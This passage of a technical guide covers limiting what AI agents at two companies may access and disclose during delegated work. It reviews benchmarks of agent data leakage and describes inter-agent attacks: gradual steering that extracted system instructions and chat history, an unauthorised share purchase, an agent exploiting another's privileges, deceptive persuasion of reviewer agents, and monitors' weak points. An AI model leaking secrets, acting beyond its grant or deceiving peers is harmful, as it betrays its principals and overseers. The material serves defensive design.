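The returned fields need as much care as the arguments. A renewal may create a new private key on the server, and the tool should confirm the renewal without returning the key or the folder that contains it. Error messages should omit both too. Auditing logs from other researchers' systems, Ma and colleagues found a case in which one agent asked another for a token for a single service, and the second agent, which had broader access, looked up the passwords for every account. Passwords for nine services entered the task's working data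 and remained there after the agents had obtained the correct token.

Ten lookups are enough to check the date before and after a renewal and to repeat a few failed calls. The limit on renewals is harder to set because the reply can get lost after a renewal succeeds. If the operations agent then tries again, a simple counter either blocks a legitimate retry or allows a second renewal. Hong (2026), in *AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications*, describes a system that gives each intended effect an identifier that stays the same across retries. The certificate tool could use such an identifier to detect the retry and return the earlier result.

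The expiry times apply to the grant, while the tokens issued under it can last only minutes. The operations agent would exchange its token for a new one at each step, so the authorisation server could stop issuing tokens as soon as someone withdrew the grant.

A standard OAuth scope cannot express most of this table. It is a list of short strings whose meaning each service defines, so a scope might permit certificate lookups without specifying which website. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that supports more detailed permissions, but the certificate service still has to count the uses itself.

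### When nobody can list the steps in advance

A narrow grant suits the certificate check because everyone knows the steps before it starts. Many tasks are less predictable. If the first company asks why its website is slow, the operations agent may need a log, then a configuration file, then something nobody thought of, and a fixed table would stop it at the first unforeseen step. Booth and colleagues ask how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when its actions are hard to predict. Narrow grants can also make an agent ask for access repeatedly. NIST warns that this teaches people to approve without thinking, and a manager who approves everything has in effect given a broad grant.

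The objection is right about the task, which is only one of the four limits. Nobody has to predict the agent's plan to decide that the first company may not see another customer's data, or that the release agent may not cancel a contract. If the second company cannot say what the task will require and lets T cover everything, the intersection becomes U ∩ R ∩ P, which still excludes other customers' certificates and the private key. The second company would lose the assurance that the release agent receives only what it needs, which is a real loss but much smaller than losing all four limits.

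A task's permissions can also expand as the work proceeds. Hong's system starts agents on customers' computers in read-only mode, with no permission to act. Agents can discuss a problem freely, but when one asks another to do something, the request becomes a task with its own identifier and permissions. If the details of an approved action change, the system asks for approval again within the same task. In the slow website example, the second company could let the operations agent read performance logs from the start and require a new grant before it changes a setting or sends the release agent any part of a configuration file. The new grant has to come from the company's own administrator or policy, not from the agents' conversation.

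Hong compared parts of this system with an application built on LangGraph, another framework for agents, in 28 runs on synthetic data. Both rejected unauthorised hand-offs, and neither sent anything when a delivery address changed after approval. Hong tested his own system, each condition had one run per configuration, and the services receiving the protected changes were mock-ups. The runs support the claim that such controls can work and don't require this particular product. They do not measure how much narrow permissions slow down open-ended work, and neither does EAIR.

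When a task's steps can't be predicted, an operator should first loosen limits on reading harmless data, while keeping strict limits on what leaves the company and on actions that nobody can undo. Strict permissions may still fail if other credentials are within the agent's reach. NIST cautions that an agent with tightly limited authority may exploit a vulnerability or find a forgotten credential while pursuing its goal.

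### The state of standards in late 2026

An operator can build most of this arrangement from existing parts. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has had token exchange on its standards track since January 2020. According to NIST, organisations can already issue tokens that are short-lived, narrow in scope and restricted to one service. In September 2026, NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

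Guidance specific to agents is less advanced. NIST's concept paper appeared in February and drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme entry for a November talk. The agency followed it with the August blog post and, on 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). It plans further posts, an online resource hub and formal publications. Operators do not yet have a finished NIST guideline on how much authority one agent should pass to another.

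At the IETF, the main gap is in how to record that one party is acting for another. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing specifications provide the necessary components but no consistent way to show this relationship across different kinds of token. Two companies could therefore both use token exchange and still disagree about where to find the agent's name. McGuinness proposes a common format, but the document is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit, and the IETF has not endorsed it. That version expired on 1 November 2026. Transaction Tokens, a separate specification still in development, would carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of calls and help ensure that its scope narrows along the way.

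The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, has a specification called AuthZEN that gives services a common way to check with a separate policy system whether to allow an action. A certificate tool could use it to check each call against the permission table. The foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), which a community group on AI identity wrote in March, describes the identity layer for fine-grained agent access as still maturing. Two companies that want to delegate now will have to agree on the names of scopes, the fields in their tokens and whose policy applies when their policies conflict.

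## Deciding what a peer may be told

The permission table limits which fields the certificate tools return, but not what the operations agent writes in its replies. If a renewal runs late, the agent may explain the delay with facts from its instructions or an earlier task, and tool permissions don't cover that explanation. Most sources are also less structured than a certificate list. A log file or an email thread mixes the one line a task needs with many it doesn't, so an agent permitted to read the file still has to decide what to repeat and to whom.

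Whether to share an item depends on whether the recipient needs it, so labelling each item secret or not secret isn't enough. The second company's engineer needs a server's folder layout to repair the server, but the release agent doesn't, so either label would be wrong for one of them.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity holds that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) lists four things that can break those norms: the sender, the recipient, the type of content, and the terms on which it is passed on. A patient expects a doctor to send test results to a specialist, but not to the patient's bank. The results are equally sensitive in both cases, and only the recipient and the purpose differ.

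An agent can apply the theory by asking three questions before it replies:

- Who receives this? The answer includes everyone who can read the reply, such as other agents in the conversation and staff with access to the logs.
- For what purpose? The purpose has to come from the delegated task, not from a reason that the requesting agent adds later.
- Would less detail do? If a yes, a date or a range completes the task, the agent should send that and keep back the record it came from.

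The last question expresses the principle of minimum disclosure, which is to send the least information that lets the task succeed.

The theory doesn't supply the norms. Between two companies, they come from contracts, data-protection law and custom, and an operator can write them down before the agents start talking. If the operator doesn't, the model has to guess them from context, and models do this badly in most published tests.

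### The ConVerse tests

*CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tested what happens when the other agent seeks more than the task requires. Each user's assistant could read personal records such as emails, calendar entries, and medical and financial documents. It had to plan a trip, arrange a home purchase or choose insurance by talking to a service provider's agent, which could offer between 158 and 184 options, depending on the field. The provider's agent helped with the plan while pursuing a hidden aim.

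The ConVerse benchmark has 12 user profiles and 864 attacks. Of the attacks, 611 are attempts to obtain private data and 253 are attempts to cause harmful actions, such as an unwanted upgrade, a cancelled appointment or a damaging email in the user's name. For the privacy attacks, a judge model (GPT-5) compared the assistant's messages with passages that the researchers had marked as private.

The paper's headline success rates are 37% to 88% for privacy attacks and 2% to 60% for security attacks. Both ranges combine travel-planning results, which cover all seven models, with averages over the three fields, which cover only four. The travel results allow a fairer comparison.

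| Model (travel planning only) | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded | Share of the plan completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 19.0% | 83.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5% | 2.2% | 65.3% |
| o3-mini | 53.4% | 17.7% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 4.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 32.6% | 90.5% |
| Grok 3 | 68.0% | 42.9% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |

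*The last column comes from the privacy tests.*

Across all three fields, 72.9% of the privacy attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded, but only 10.7% of the security attacks did. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent that refuses harmful actions will also guard information. A plausible reason is that cancelling a policy is more obviously a decision than answering a question, which looks like part of the work.

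Gomaa and colleagues sorted the private data into three classes, and their results for Claude Sonnet 4 show how much the class matters.

| Class of data | Example | Proper response | Attacks that succeeded, insurance | Attacks that succeeded, property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the task | The user's employer, when planning a holiday | Withhold | 57.7% | 71.7% |
| Related but private | The dates of past trips, when planning a new one | Withhold | 83.2% | 77.8% |
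| Related and useful | The user's possessions, when insuring them | Share in less detail | 94.1% | 90.9% |

The order is the same in both fields, although the margins of error reach 18 percentage points and some of them overlap. Useful data is the hard case because the assistant can't withhold all of it. An insurer needs to know roughly what a home contains, so an assistant that blocks everything about the user's possessions can't arrange cover, but one that allows any discussion of them may send the itemised list. In one conversation, the assistant needed only to confirm that its user owned climbing and diving equipment, but it gave the date, price and shop for each purchase.

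In the conversations that Gomaa and colleagues examined closely, the assistants never checked whether the provider needed what it asked for. Models also seem to become less careful when the information is relevant to the task. Attacks on health data succeeded 96.2% of the time in insurance, where health is relevant, and 50.0% in property.

A filter that can only allow or block data will either stop the task or let too much through. The agent needs a less detailed version of the data, such as a price range in place of the user's salary and savings. An operator can often prepare this version in advance.

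### Whether more capable models leak more

Gomaa and colleagues concluded that stronger models leak more. GPT-5 fits that pattern well, but the other six models fit it only loosely. Grok 3 completed more of its travel plans than GPT-5, yet privacy attacks on it succeeded about 20 percentage points less often. Claude Haiku 3.5 completed only two-thirds of its plans, and an assistant that does less of the task has fewer chances to reveal anything.

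*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) found a closer link between how much a model shared and how much it leaked. The study ran seven small and medium-sized open-weight models in 4,410 simulated pairings of two agents, each with memories of its own user. Qwen3 4B Instruct shared about 40% of the facts its tasks required and about 4% of those it should have withheld, while Llama 3.1 8B shared about 26% and 1%. No model shared a high proportion of the required facts while leaking little. Model size did not explain the leakage, since the Qwen models with 4 billion parameters leaked more than the one with 30 billion. Instructing the agents to put the task first increased leakage by 39% and the sharing of required facts by 17%.

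Results for the newest models vary too widely to support a general rule. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and agent software on 936 tasks that involved applications such as email, documents and calendars, with no attacker. All 12 combinations completed more than 93% of the tasks, but their leak rates ranged from 32.5% to 94.4%. In one example, an agent running GPT-6 Astra sent a hiring manager an update about a candidate and included a background-check record that the update didn't need.

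| Model and agent software | Tasks completed | Leak rate, one run | Leaked in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
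| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates probably overstate everyday leakage, because Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to encourage oversharing and kept only those on which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked. The differences between models are more informative than the rates. The agent software also affects leakage. Claude Opus 5 leaked 11 percentage points more often in OpenClaw than in Claude Code.

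On average, agents leaked 84.7% of personal preferences and 76.5% of booking details, but only 17.1% of credit-card information. They seem to recognise data that would look secret anywhere, but to be careless with data that is sensitive only in certain contexts. If the same holds for the operations agent, it is more likely to give away a customer's name or a server's layout than the private key.

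Goel and Gurevych found a similar spread among 15 models, again on scenarios chosen to provoke leaks. Gemini 3.1 Pro included the required information in 96.6% of scenarios and leaked in 98.3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 included it in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) found that most leaks happen on steps where the agent completes its task but shares more than the recipients are authorised to know. A test that checks only whether the task succeeded will miss these leaks, so an operator has to test disclosure separately, using the same model and software it plans to deploy.

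### Sharing enough and withholding the rest

An agent can avoid every leak by refusing to talk. One model in Goel and Gurevych's tests leaked in only 18.8% of scenarios, but it refused 41.9% of them and leaked in 32.4% of those it attempted. Refusing can also do harm without protecting anything. If an operations agent withholds the certificate's public expiry date, the website may launch with an expired certificate.

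*MAGPIE*, a benchmark of negotiations between agents, makes the choice harder by building private facts into the problem. The first version (Juneja, Albalak and colleagues, 2025) has 158 tasks, including one in which research teams divide 200 graphics processors while each keeps some details of its project confidential. Models had trouble even recognising what was private, classing between 25.2% and 43.6% of private items as shareable, compared with 10.2% for people.

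When agents leaked no more than 10% of the private information, they reached agreement 10.8% of the time and succeeded 6.3% of the time, compared with 51% and 29.7% overall. This correlation doesn't show that protecting privacy caused the failures, because agents that say little, for whatever reason, will leak little and also agree on little. Leaks were much more common when agents questioned one another. GPT-4o leaked in 16.0% of cases when the agents did not ask about one another's data, and in 59.9% when they did and could earn extra points for extracting figures.

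The second version of *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) has 200 tasks and tests whether telling agents exactly which items are private reduces leaks. With that instruction, GPT-5's leakage fell from 35.1% of private items to 25.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 56.0% to 50.7%. (The abstract gives 35.1% as GPT-5's figure with the instruction, but the results table gives 25.0%.) Most leaks were partial, such as hints, and GPT-5 fully disclosed only 5.0% of the items it was told to protect. A list of private items is therefore worth giving to an agent, but the agent won't reliably keep those items private.

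*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found less conflict between sharing and withholding. Its benchmark has 160 workplace scenarios in which three to five agents hold different facts and can write to the whole group or privately. Each agent's instructions list what it may share and what it must withhold. The overall score is the geometric mean of how well agents share, how well they ask for what they need, how quickly they obtain it and how rarely they violate privacy. A very poor result on one measure therefore pulls down the whole score. GPT-5 scored highest, at 0.62 out of 1.

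Some changes improved both sharing and privacy. One added a model call before each turn to analyse what the other agents knew and wanted. This raised GPT-4o's sharing score from 0.44 to 0.52 and reduced its privacy violations from 9.2% to 1.9%. For Llama 4 Maverick, sharing rose from 0.61 to 0.67 and violations fell from 24.3% to 6.7%. The models were weakest at asking questions, where none scored above 0.32. In 79.8% of the failures, the agent never asked anyone. The specialists in the EAIR delegation test had the same weakness.

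The two benchmarks probably differ because they treat private facts differently. In MAGPIE, the private facts are directly relevant to the solution, as a buyer's maximum price is in a negotiation, so withholding them can make agreement harder. In SOTOPIA-TOM, agents can get everything they need from facts the others are allowed to share. The certificate check resembles SOTOPIA-TOM because the release agent can finish its checklist without learning anything private.

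### Training an agent to protect its principal

The tests so far used models as their developers had released them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, trained three small open-weight models to protect their principals' interests in situations such as bargaining. During training, a second model with no access to the principal's records read each reply and tried to work out the private facts. Each reply then received a reward:

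R = U − 0.5 L

U and L both range from 0 to 1. U measures how far the reply advances the principal's task. L is the share of private information the second model could recover, with the most serious facts counting three times as much as the least serious.

The formula gives a score of 0 to a refusal that achieves nothing and leaks nothing, and 0.5 to a reply that fully advances the task but leaks everything. This discourages needless refusals, but it also means that a useful enough reply can make up for any leak. That may be acceptable when the secret is a tenant's budget, but not when it is a private key.

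| Model | Leakage before training | Leakage after training | Task utility before training | Task utility after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% | 19.0% | 52.5% | 59.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 5.6% | 58.1% | 62.8% |
| Marin-8B | 56.6% | 13.0% | 51.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3% | Not trained | 65.0% | Not trained |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.3% | Not trained | 65.8% | Not trained |

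Training reduced leakage by 31 to 44 points and made the replies more useful. More than 80% of the reduction remained when Huang and colleagues tested two of the models against an opponent from a different developer. Instructions alone were much less reliable. A prompt about loyalty cut Llama's leakage to 19.3%, but it barely changed Marin's and slightly increased Claude Opus 4.8's. The two large commercial models had the highest utility and leaked far less than the untrained small ones, the opposite of the pattern in ConVerse.

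The training also taught the models to resist manipulated evidence, but training for both aims together produced weaker results on each than training for that aim alone. After training, Qwen3-4B made the right decision in 65.7% of the manipulation tests, down from 73.2% with the loyalty prompt alone. The trained models still leaked, typically by adding a supporting fact that nobody had asked for. Huang and colleagues measured leakage in single replies, so their results don't show whether the restraint lasts through a long conversation.

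An agent that protects its principal too well might also conceal something that the other side has a right to know. Huang and colleagues excluded cases where disclosure is compulsory, such as earlier visa refusals in an immigration application. They found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1% of replies, with similar rates before and after training. In the certificate check, the second company may have to warn the first if someone steals the private key, and loyalty to the second company does not justify its agent hiding the theft.

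### What the operations agent may tell the release agent

Many operators can't retrain the model they use, but they can still decide in advance what it should disclose. A short table is enough for the certificate check.

| Information | Decision | What the release agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date of the website's certificate | Share | The exact date |
| Result of an approved renewal | Share | Success or failure, and the new date |
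| Servers that use the certificate | Generalise | Whether the new certificate is live on all of the website's servers |
| Cause of a failed renewal | Generalise | That the fault is at the second company, and whom to contact |
| Other customers' certificates | Withhold | Nothing, including how many there are |
| The private key, its location and any password for it | Withhold | A plain refusal |
| Theft of the private key | Share through staff | A warning from the second company, without the key |

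In this table, the server details correspond to ConVerse's useful data. The release manager needs to know whether visitors will see the new certificate. Server names, software versions and folder paths don't help with that, but they could help someone plan an attack. The private key can't be summarised safely, because even part of it could help a thief, and nothing on the checklist requires it. The agent should therefore refuse to share it, whoever asks, whatever their reason and however often they ask.

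Where possible, software should assemble the reply from the approved values instead of letting the model write it freely, since even trained models add facts that nobody requested. If the table doesn't cover a question, the operations agent can send it to a named person at the second company, who answers it and adds a row if the question is likely to recur. Before the agents go live, the operator should count both the needed facts they fail to provide and the protected facts they disclose, because an agent that never answers would get a perfect score on a test that counts only leaks.

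## Recognising gradual steering towards a secret

A disclosure table determines how the operations agent should answer a single question. Delegated work usually involves many questions, and an agent that answers each one sensibly can still end up revealing something it would have refused to disclose at the start.

Gradual steering is hard to recognise partly because the agent tends to judge each message alone. Most requests in a working conversation are reasonable, so the agent agrees to them without considering how much the other side has already learned or how far the conversation has moved from the task.

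An agent's earlier answers also become context for its later ones. Once it has discussed a subject, its context contains evidence that it was willing to do so, and the next question looks like a continuation of the same task.

Unless software records and enforces an agent's refusal, the model evaluates the request again each time it is repeated. Because model output is partly random, the agent can refuse a request and later grant it even though nothing relevant has changed.

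### Demonstrations and real cases

In the two demonstrations that Palo Alto Networks published in October 2025, a financial assistant passed a user's request for market news to a hostile research agent. The research agent supplied the news, but first it made requests of its own. That made it the requesting agent, although the assistant had opened the session.

In the first demonstration, the assistant revealed its system instructions (the standing text that tells an agent how to behave), the user's chat history and descriptions of its tools. The log has 17 entries between the delegated request and the final answer. In the second, the assistant bought ten shares without the user's knowledge or consent. That demonstration assumed that the research agent already knew which tools the assistant had.

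The demonstrations show that such an attack is feasible, but not how often it would succeed, because the company presents one successful conversation of each kind and doesn't report how many attempts it made. Neither attack needed a flaw in A2A, and the company knew of no real cases.

*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), an August post for the company Pillar Security, describes a later case, which the company considers the first practical example of one agent exploiting another in production. The agents ran in the public code repository of Google's Agent Development Kit. According to the OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026), an attacker could have reached credentials and tampered with proposed code changes. Google deleted the vulnerable workflows and patched the flaws after the researchers demonstrated the exploit. One agent gained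 the use of another's greater privileges, so the case has more in common with Hardy's compiler than with steering over a long conversation.

### How often an agent gives in

Counts of gradual steering come from experiments. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, an October study by Raghav (2026), put two agents in a simulated workspace with a shared team channel. The peer agent had the ordinary job of reading a configuration file and writing a short status report. Its operator had also told it never to share one protected value, such as an access token for deploying software, a reserve price or a capacity figure. The requesting agent openly asked for that value for up to 20 rounds, each made up of its message and the peer agent's response.

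All the values were random fakes. A leak counted only if the complete value appeared in something the peer agent wrote, such as a message or a file, and not just in its private reasoning.

| Model holding the value | Conversations under pressure | Conversations that leaked | Control conversations that leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 152 | 66 (43%) | 0 of 78 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 238 | 146 (61%) | 0 of 58 |

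*These are the development conversations, which Raghav used to build the warning systems described below.*

In most of the control conversations, the other agent asked only about the ordinary task. In 25 of the control conversations with Qwen3-32B, there was no other agent. No control conversation leaked the secret, so the leaks in the other conversations came from requests for it and not from carelessness in routine work.

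These results don't show that gpt-oss-20b is more prone to leaking than Qwen3-32B, because the two models faced different requesting models, which took different approaches. gpt-oss-20b mostly refused the approach that worked on Qwen3-32B, so Raghav looked for another that would produce both leaks and refusals, which a study of warning signs needs. gpt-oss-20b also reasoned before it answered, while Qwen3-32B ran with its reasoning switched off. Of gpt-oss-20b's 146 leaks, 143 went into a file, which Raghav thinks may reflect careless copying as much as giving in.

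The same selection makes both rates a poor guide to models in general. Raghav passed over Granite-4.2-8B because it never deliberately shared the value, which left nothing to predict. Gemma-4-31B almost never leaked under one approach but leaked every time in a small batch under another. A leak rate therefore applies only to a particular model and approach, and an agent that withstands one requester may still leak to another.

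In a later analysis of 77 Qwen3-32B leaks, the agent had refused or hedged before leaking in 51. Agents with no rule from the operator disclosed the secret in the first round or two, while those given a rule that stated the consequences of disclosure typically refused for several rounds before some of them gave in. A written rule is worth having, but in many conversations it only delayed the leak.

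An automated judge labelled 44 of Qwen3-32B's 66 leaks deliberate and 16 accidental. In the accidental leaks, the agent revealed the secret while refusing to share it or while giving an illustration.

### How small risks add up

If an agent has the same chance p of leaking in every round, and the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one leak in n rounds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has an independent 2% chance of leaking a secret in each round, the chance that it leaks the secret within 20 rounds is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A model that looks safe when tested on single messages could therefore leak the secret in about a third of 20-round conversations.

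In practice, each round depends on the earlier ones because the model reads the whole history each time. An earlier refusal may make another refusal more likely, while an earlier concession may make it less likely. The requesting agent also learns from each reply. If the chance of a leak began at 2% and rose by half a percentage point each round, the chance of at least one leak over 20 rounds would be about 76%.

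The risk also varies between conversations. Suppose that one conversation in ten has a 20% risk of a leak per round and the rest have none. The average risk in the first round is still 2%, but only about 10% of conversations leak within 20 rounds, because the vulnerable ones leak early and the others never do.

Published timings look more like this last case, with most leaks coming early. Sharma and colleagues simulated agents with no attacker among them and found that leakage per round peaked in the first or second of six rounds and then fell for almost every model. Compared with a single round, six rounds tripled the total leakage of Qwen3 4B Thinking, raised that of Llama 3.1 8B by 40% and left that of Qwen3 8B Thinking about the same. With an instruction to protect personal information, six rounds multiplied Qwen3 4B Thinking's leakage by about one and a half instead of three.

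In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran 970 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns. A protected value was disclosed in 339 of them, first appearing in the second or third turn in 211 (62%) and between the eleventh and twentieth in 66 (19%). On average, there were more than 100 first disclosures per turn in turns two and three, and about 7 per turn in the second half. But the turns followed a script, and one kind of turn accounted for more than half of all disclosures, so the timing may partly reflect where the script placed that kind of turn.

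An operator can measure gradual leakage on its own system. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) describes a test for ten-turn conversations with a model that retrieves documents. At each turn, the test counts only the protected items that were not already in the model's input and keeps a running total. An operator can run it with the full history, with only the last few turns or with the history cleared to see how much of the leakage depends on what the agent remembers.

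### Pressure to approve an action

Steering can also aim at an action, as in the share purchase. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that approved or rejected proposals. One reviewed data-protection compliance, another reviewed code with a security weakness, and a third compared a research report with the plan its researchers had registered in advance. There were grounds for rejecting every proposal. The two sides in each exchange had at most four turns each.

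| Instruction to the agent making the proposal | Increase in approvals |
|---|---|
| Persuade | 18.9 percentage points |
| Deceive | 31.2 percentage points |
| Coerce | 5.7 percentage points |

These figures measure the effect of giving the instruction, which agents did not always follow. Some refused to make threats, and 57% of the conversations meant to test honest persuasion contained a false claim. The design also raised all three figures, because the reviewer had further chances to approve after a rejection, whereas in the comparison runs its first decision ended the conversation.

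The reviewers resisted threats much better than falsehoods, partly because they could not check some of the false statements. When they rejected a proposal after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time, and none of them gave a threat as a reason for approving. An agent that resists open pressure may still act on a plausible lie, so a renewal needs an approval on record.

### Comparing each request with the original task

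The steering in the demonstrations led away from the user's request, so Palo Alto Networks proposes that the agent's software store a summary of the user's original intent before the conversation starts. The software would then compare each instruction from the other agent with this summary, which the company calls a task anchor. If an instruction departed too far from the anchor, the software would flag a possible attack and end the session.

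This check has a good chance of working in the demonstrations, because a request for market news has nothing to do with buying shares or revealing a chat history. But the company gives no test results. In August 2026, Google described related products, including one that compares an agent's intended use of a tool with business rules and another that looks for attacks spread over several turns. Operators can therefore buy such checks, but product descriptions aren't evidence of how many attacks the checks stop.

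A relevance check is weakest when the secret is closely related to the task. In the certificate check, the private key is closely related to the certificate, so a comparison of topics might let through a question about the key. ConVerse found a similar weakness in agents, which gave up more of the data relevant to their task than of unrelated data.

The operations agent also can't see the release manager's original request. If it judged later requests against the release agent's first message, the release agent would be setting the standard for its own requests.

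The second company should instead use the grant as the reference point, since nothing in the conversation can alter it. A model that judges relevance can still help with questions the permission table doesn't cover, as long as it can only add refusals, not override them.

### Judging the whole conversation

A monitor can instead read the entire exchange and raise an alarm when the agent seems about to give in. Unlike the task anchor, this approach has test results. Raghav compared several monitors that scored each of the peer agent's model calls before the agent had written anything. Each call produces one reply or one tool use.

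The most accurate monitor was a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it reads). An untrained text monitor read the conversation and tool results, with the secret masked, and estimated whether the next reply would reveal it.

| Monitor, on new Qwen3-32B conversations | Leaking calls caught | Calls flagged in conversations that never leaked |
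|---|---|---|
| Probe | 31 of 38 (82%) | 5.5% |
| Untrained text monitor | 10 of 38 (26%) | 4.8% |
| Probe with a stricter threshold | 8 of 38 (21%) | 0.1% |

Showing a general-purpose monitor the whole conversation was therefore not enough. The probe had the advantage of training on labelled leaks, and a simple text classifier trained on the same examples did nearly as well. Most operators can't see the activations of the commercial models they use, so they could use the classifier but not the probe. But they would need labelled examples from their own systems, and the classifier may do worse elsewhere because Raghav's six scenarios shared one template.

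The warnings also came late. Raghav measured how often the monitors ranked a leaking call above a harmless one from the same scenario and round, where guessing would succeed half the time. In development conversations, the probe scored 96% for the call that leaked and 75% for the call before it, but only 53% for predicting whether a conversation would ever leak. When Raghav reran conversations from the same point, they often ended differently, so the outcome may not have been settled any earlier.

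False alarms add up over a conversation, as small risks of a leak do. If an alarm flags 5% of harmless calls, and the calls are independent, it would interrupt 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of harmless conversations with 20 calls. Raghav's conversations without a leak had a median of 23 scored calls, for which the formula predicts 69%. The probe flagged at least one call in 59% of these conversations, which is somewhat lower because the flags clustered in the same conversations. It also flagged 12 of 19 control conversations, in which nobody had asked for the value.

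An operator that stops the agent at every flag would therefore stop most legitimate work. The stricter threshold in the table largely avoids this, flagging only 2 of the 51 conversations that resisted pressure, but it missed most of the leaks. The more sensitive setting suits a system that holds back one reply for a further check and lets the conversation continue. Only 24% of flagged calls were real leaks, so most of those checks would find nothing.

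The further check needs information the first monitor didn't have, such as the drafted reply. Pairing the probe with a second monitor that read the same input caught no more leaks. For a secret with a fixed form, such as a private key, the check can be a simple filter that searches the draft for it. Raghav points out that such a filter would have caught every leak in the study, because all the secrets were exact strings. The filter must cover all of the agent's output, because 29 of Qwen3-32B's 66 leaks were in an ordinary closing reply, which a filter on tool calls alone would miss.

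A filter can also take the recipient into account. Ogundoyin and Ikram's filter detects protected values and alters only those the recipient isn't allowed to have. It reduced remaining disclosures from 96.7% to 29.25% and preserved 94.1% of the permitted ones, whereas blanket redaction preserved 20.5%. Nearly all of the remaining leaks occurred because the detector failed to recognise the value. A private key is easier to recognise than a paraphrased fact, so a filter should be better at catching a key than a description of another customer's servers.

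Checking messages one at a time could miss a secret that someone can piece together from several harmless answers. Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for this in 179,098 cases, including pairs of messages and pairs of agents, and confirmed no instances. But they cite earlier work in which combining harmless answers from several agents revealed facts that no single agent had stated. The risk probably depends on the data, and is greater for facts about a shared server than for a private key, which nobody can infer from an expiry date.

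### Limiting the number of turns

Limiting the number of turns gives an agent fewer chances to leak a secret, and it does not require judging anyone's intentions. If every round carries the same independent 2% risk of a leak, cutting a conversation from 20 rounds to 5 lowers the overall risk from 33% to about 10%.

The actual benefit of limiting conversation length is likely to be smaller, because so many leaks come early. If Ogundoyin and Ikram's conversations had stopped after ten turns, 81% of the first disclosures would still have happened. Stopping after three turns would have left 68% and made most useful work impossible. Sharma and colleagues' comparison of one round with six suggests that a limit would help some models a lot and others hardly at all.

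Influencing longer work may take more time. In another test by Smith and colleagues, an agent tried over up to 16 turns to draw a fellow researcher towards an unproductive line of work, which made a change of direction 21 percentage points more likely. Shorter conversations had much less influence, and longer ones added little.

All of these studies varied or recorded conversation length, but none tested a limit on it as a defence against a requesting agent that knows about the limit and can adapt. A limit should still cause little disruption when the task is short and predictable. The limit has to apply to each grant rather than each session, because a new session would otherwise reset the count.

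### Making a refusal binding

Based on Raghav's counts, refusals seem to be the most promising place to intervene. Of the 77 leaks analysed, 26 came without any earlier resistance. Treating the first refusal or hedge as final could have prevented up to 51 others. Preventing all 51 would have required software to recognise every refusal, including vague ones, and identify which item it concerned.

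A binding refusal has to be enforced outside the model. When the operations agent declines to share an item, its software records the decision and blocks that item for the rest of the session, both in tool calls and in outgoing messages. The agent can still discuss the request but can no longer share the item. Only a new grant from the second company's administrator can lift the block.

Neither Raghav nor Smith and colleagues tested this directly. The comparison runs in *Inter-Agent Influence* come closest, because the reviewer's first decision was final. But the proposing agents had different instructions in those runs, so we can't tell how much of the increase in approvals a final rejection would have prevented.

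The drawback is that mistakes become binding too. If the operations agent wrongly refuses to give the public expiry date, the release agent can't correct the mistake by explaining, and the refusal could delay the launch. The software should therefore apply permanent blocks only to items that the disclosure table lists as withheld, and should send any other refusal to a named member of staff.

### Session rules for the certificate check

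An ordinary launch check needs two requests, one for the expiry date and one for a renewal. A limit of ten requests leaves room for failed calls and follow-up questions. Ten is an example, like the numbers in the permission table.

| Event | What the second company's software does |
|---|---|
| The release agent asks for a permitted field | Checks the grant, calls the tool and returns the approved value |
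| The operations agent refuses an item that the disclosure table withholds | Records the refusal and blocks the item for the rest of the session |
| The release agent asks for that item again | Repeats the refusal without asking the model to reconsider |
| A drafted reply contains the private key | Stops the reply, ends the session and alerts staff |
| The release agent makes its tenth request | Answers it if permitted, then refers further questions to a named person |
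| The release agent opens a new session for the same launch | Carries over the blocked items and the number of requests |

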